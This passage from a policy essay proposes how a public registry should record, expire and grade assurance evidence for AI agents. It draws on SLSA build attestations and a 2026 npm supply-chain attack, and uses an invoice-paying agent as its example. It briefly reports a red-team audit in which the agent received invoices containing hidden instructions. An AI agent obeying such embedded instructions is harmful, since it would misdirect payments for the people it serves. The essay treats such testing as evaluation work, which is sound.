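Software developers have a mature system for a related problem, which is checking whether a downloaded program came from the source code its developer published. GitHub's *Artifact attestations* describes an attestation as a signed record that can link a program to the exact version of its source code, the instructions that built it and the event that started the build. SLSA, an industry specification, defines levels of protection against tampering between the source code and the finished program.

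GitHub warns that an attestation does not guarantee that a program is secure, and that it is of no benefit unless somebody verifies it. The SLSA specification states that it does not cover whether the programmers followed secure practices or whether the producer is deliberately making malicious software. A program's SLSA level also doesn't cover the components it depends on. If the invoice agent uses another company's software to open PDFs, the agent can have a high level even if the PDF reader has none.

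In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files in 42 software packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) reports that every file had a cryptographically valid attestation, which correctly identified the usual source, build system and build instructions. The attackers had run their own code inside the legitimate build process, so the attestations were accurate even though the software was malicious.

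Several reports described the attestations as SLSA Level 3, which requires each build to be isolated from others. The build system did not meet that requirement, and according to SLSA, a system that did would have prevented the attack. npm's default attestations reach only Level 2. People took a valid signature as evidence of a higher level than the system had reached.

A check that the program came from the expected build system would also have passed. Both builds that published malicious files had ended in failure, which was a warning sign, but standard verification tools do not check how a build ended. Such a check resembles the first question in a declaration of scope, whether the process finished properly.

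For the invoice agent, an attestation could help show that the vendor's current software is the build the auditors tested, but it would not cover the customer's settings. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguish an agent from an instance of it, which has a particular user's tools, memory and history. They want certificates to apply to instances, because two instances of the same agent can behave differently. The director's instance can edit the supplier file and the one tested in June could not, although both may run the same vendor software.

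Koch's scheme limits what each type of evidence can show. A list of software components cannot show that a program meets its requirements, and a review by a language model cannot show that the reviewer was independent. If a vendor submits a build attestation as evidence that its agent resists fraud, the registry should record the attestation under "version" and leave the fraud field at "none found".

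### Expiry and withdrawal

The conditions in the entry matter because agents change often. Suppose an agent undergoes important changes at random, about four times a year. The chance that it has had none since its audit is 72% after one month, 37% after three months, 14% after six months and 2% after a year. Yearly renewal, which New York requires for its bias audits, would therefore usually leave the entry showing a result for an agent that had since changed.

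Staufer and colleagues call such conditions obsolescence criteria. Their examples are substantial further training of the model, changes to system components, and use in a new setting. Koch adds changes to the requirements, the policy, and the hardware.

The registry will not receive reports of every change, such as when an administrator relaxed the filter in November. Under Koch's rule, incomplete information about changes is not evidence that nothing changed. The entry should therefore read "the vendor has reported no changes since 26 June" instead of "unchanged", with a note that customers must check their own settings.

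Expired evidence is not bad evidence, so the entry needs different words for different events:

- *Expired*: the date has passed.
- *Void*: a listed condition has been met, such as a new model.
- *Suspended*: somebody is investigating a problem.
- *Withdrawn*: the assessor no longer stands by the report.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes certificates that an issuer can suspend or revoke after a serious incident, a change in the model's behaviour or a change in the rules. The issuer would publish each revocation so that insurers, regulators and operators all see the same status.

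The registry needs rules for who can make these changes, because vendors who could delete entries would delete the unfavourable ones. Pautsch and colleagues leave open who should have the authority to revoke an agent's listing. For assurance evidence, a reasonable division would let vendors report changes, assessors withdraw their own reports, and the registry mark evidence as expired or void, but let no one erase the history.

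Old evidence should also stop counting in the registry's search results. In December, a void audit should not put the invoice agent in the results for "audited payment agents" unless the user asks for past results. Other websites may copy the entry, so Pautsch and colleagues want copies to pick up status changes within a fixed time. The registry should also notify existing customers, because a finance director who read the entry in July is unlikely to look it up again in October without a reason. Levy and Berger describe an agent in an aerospace company's legal department, and nobody there could say who would find out if it stopped working properly.

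### Two wordings of the same entry

A vendor could summarise the evidence like this:

> Independently audited in June 2026. Blocked 100% of fraudulent invoices. 92% accuracy.

An auditor tested the agent in June, the agent paid none of the 300 hostile invoices, and the vendor reports a score of 92%. But the vendor supplied the hostile invoices and paid the auditor, the test covered only one kind of fraud, and the agent has since changed. The "100%" also leaves out the 12 unfinished runs.

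The registry could write this instead:

> In June 2026, version 2.4 paid none of 300 invoices that contained hidden instructions. Another 12 runs did not finish. The vendor supplied the invoices, paid the auditor and could have blocked the report. Nobody tested invoices with changed account numbers. The vendor replaced the model in October, so this result does not cover the current version. The vendor also claims a 92% benchmark score but has provided no supporting document.

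The second version is several times as long, and a vendor will not want it in a brochure. Where space is limited, the registry could supply a shorter one: "June 2026 test of version 2.4: void since October". This leaves out most of the limits but keeps the most important one for anyone buying in December, which is that the test is no longer valid.

### Listing, limits or grades

A registry can choose from three main policies. The estimates below assume 1,000 reports a year. For each report, they allow 15 minutes to record that it exists, two hours to fill in and check the structured fields, or a full day for each of two raters to agree on a grade.

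| | List the evidence only | List it with structured limits | Publish a quality grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a vendor could game it | Buy the cheapest report | Choose an easy claim or withhold details | Learn what the raters reward |
| Staff time | 250 hours | 2,000 hours | 16,000 hours |
| Exposure to lawsuits | Low | Moderate: a factual error could harm a vendor | High: buyers and vendors can both dispute the grade |
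| Old results | Only the date gives a warning | Conditions and expiry dates mark them | The grade may outlast the version it describes |
| What a badge conveys | "Audited" | "Listed", unless the badge includes a limit | "High" |

Only listing audit reports takes little effort, but it gives vendors the least reason to pay for a demanding audit, because every report looks the same. Structured fields for the limits of the evidence do not stop gaming, but they make it easier to see. A vendor can still choose an easy claim to test, but the entry will state that claim. If the vendor does not disclose what access the auditor had, the entry will show "not disclosed".

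Recording the limits of the evidence would take about eight times as much labor as a bare listing, roughly one full-time employee instead of seven weeks' work. The registry could reduce this by having assessors fill in a standard form and checking a random sample of the forms against the full reports.

Grades are most useful to readers who won't study a table. A shop owner choosing an invoice agent may have ten minutes and no finance director, and even a grade that is sometimes wrong can help. But a grade of "High" doesn't show what was tested. The June audit could earn a high grade for its test of hidden instructions, and the shop owner might take that grade as evidence that the agent also protects against changed account numbers.

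A registry can record quality judgements made by others. SLSA has a format in which a trusted verifier checks several pieces of evidence and publishes one signed summary, so others don't have to repeat the checks. An insurer could do the same for payment agents. It might require an auditor the vendor did not choose to test the current version on 3,000 invoices with changed account numbers. The registry would then record "meets this insurer's 2026 requirements for payment agents", with a link to the requirements and an expiry date. The insurer would pay for the judgement and bear most of the liability for it, and another insurer could publish a different one. Insurers have their own interests, but an insurer that pays for fraud losses has a reason to be strict.

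Badges remain the weakest point of structured limits. The registry would do better to issue a badge than to refuse, because vendors would otherwise make their own. It should serve the badge from its own website, so that the text changes as soon as the evidence expires or becomes void, and forbid vendors to describe a listing as approval, as the FDA does for registered factories. The badge's text also needs the version and date, because a screenshot in a brochure would still go out of date.

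The choice between limits and grades depends mainly on whether buyers read the fields. If finance directors given the full entry still believe that the audit covered changed account numbers, the extra 1,750 hours a year have achieved little. The registry should then move that exclusion to the top of the page before adding more fields.
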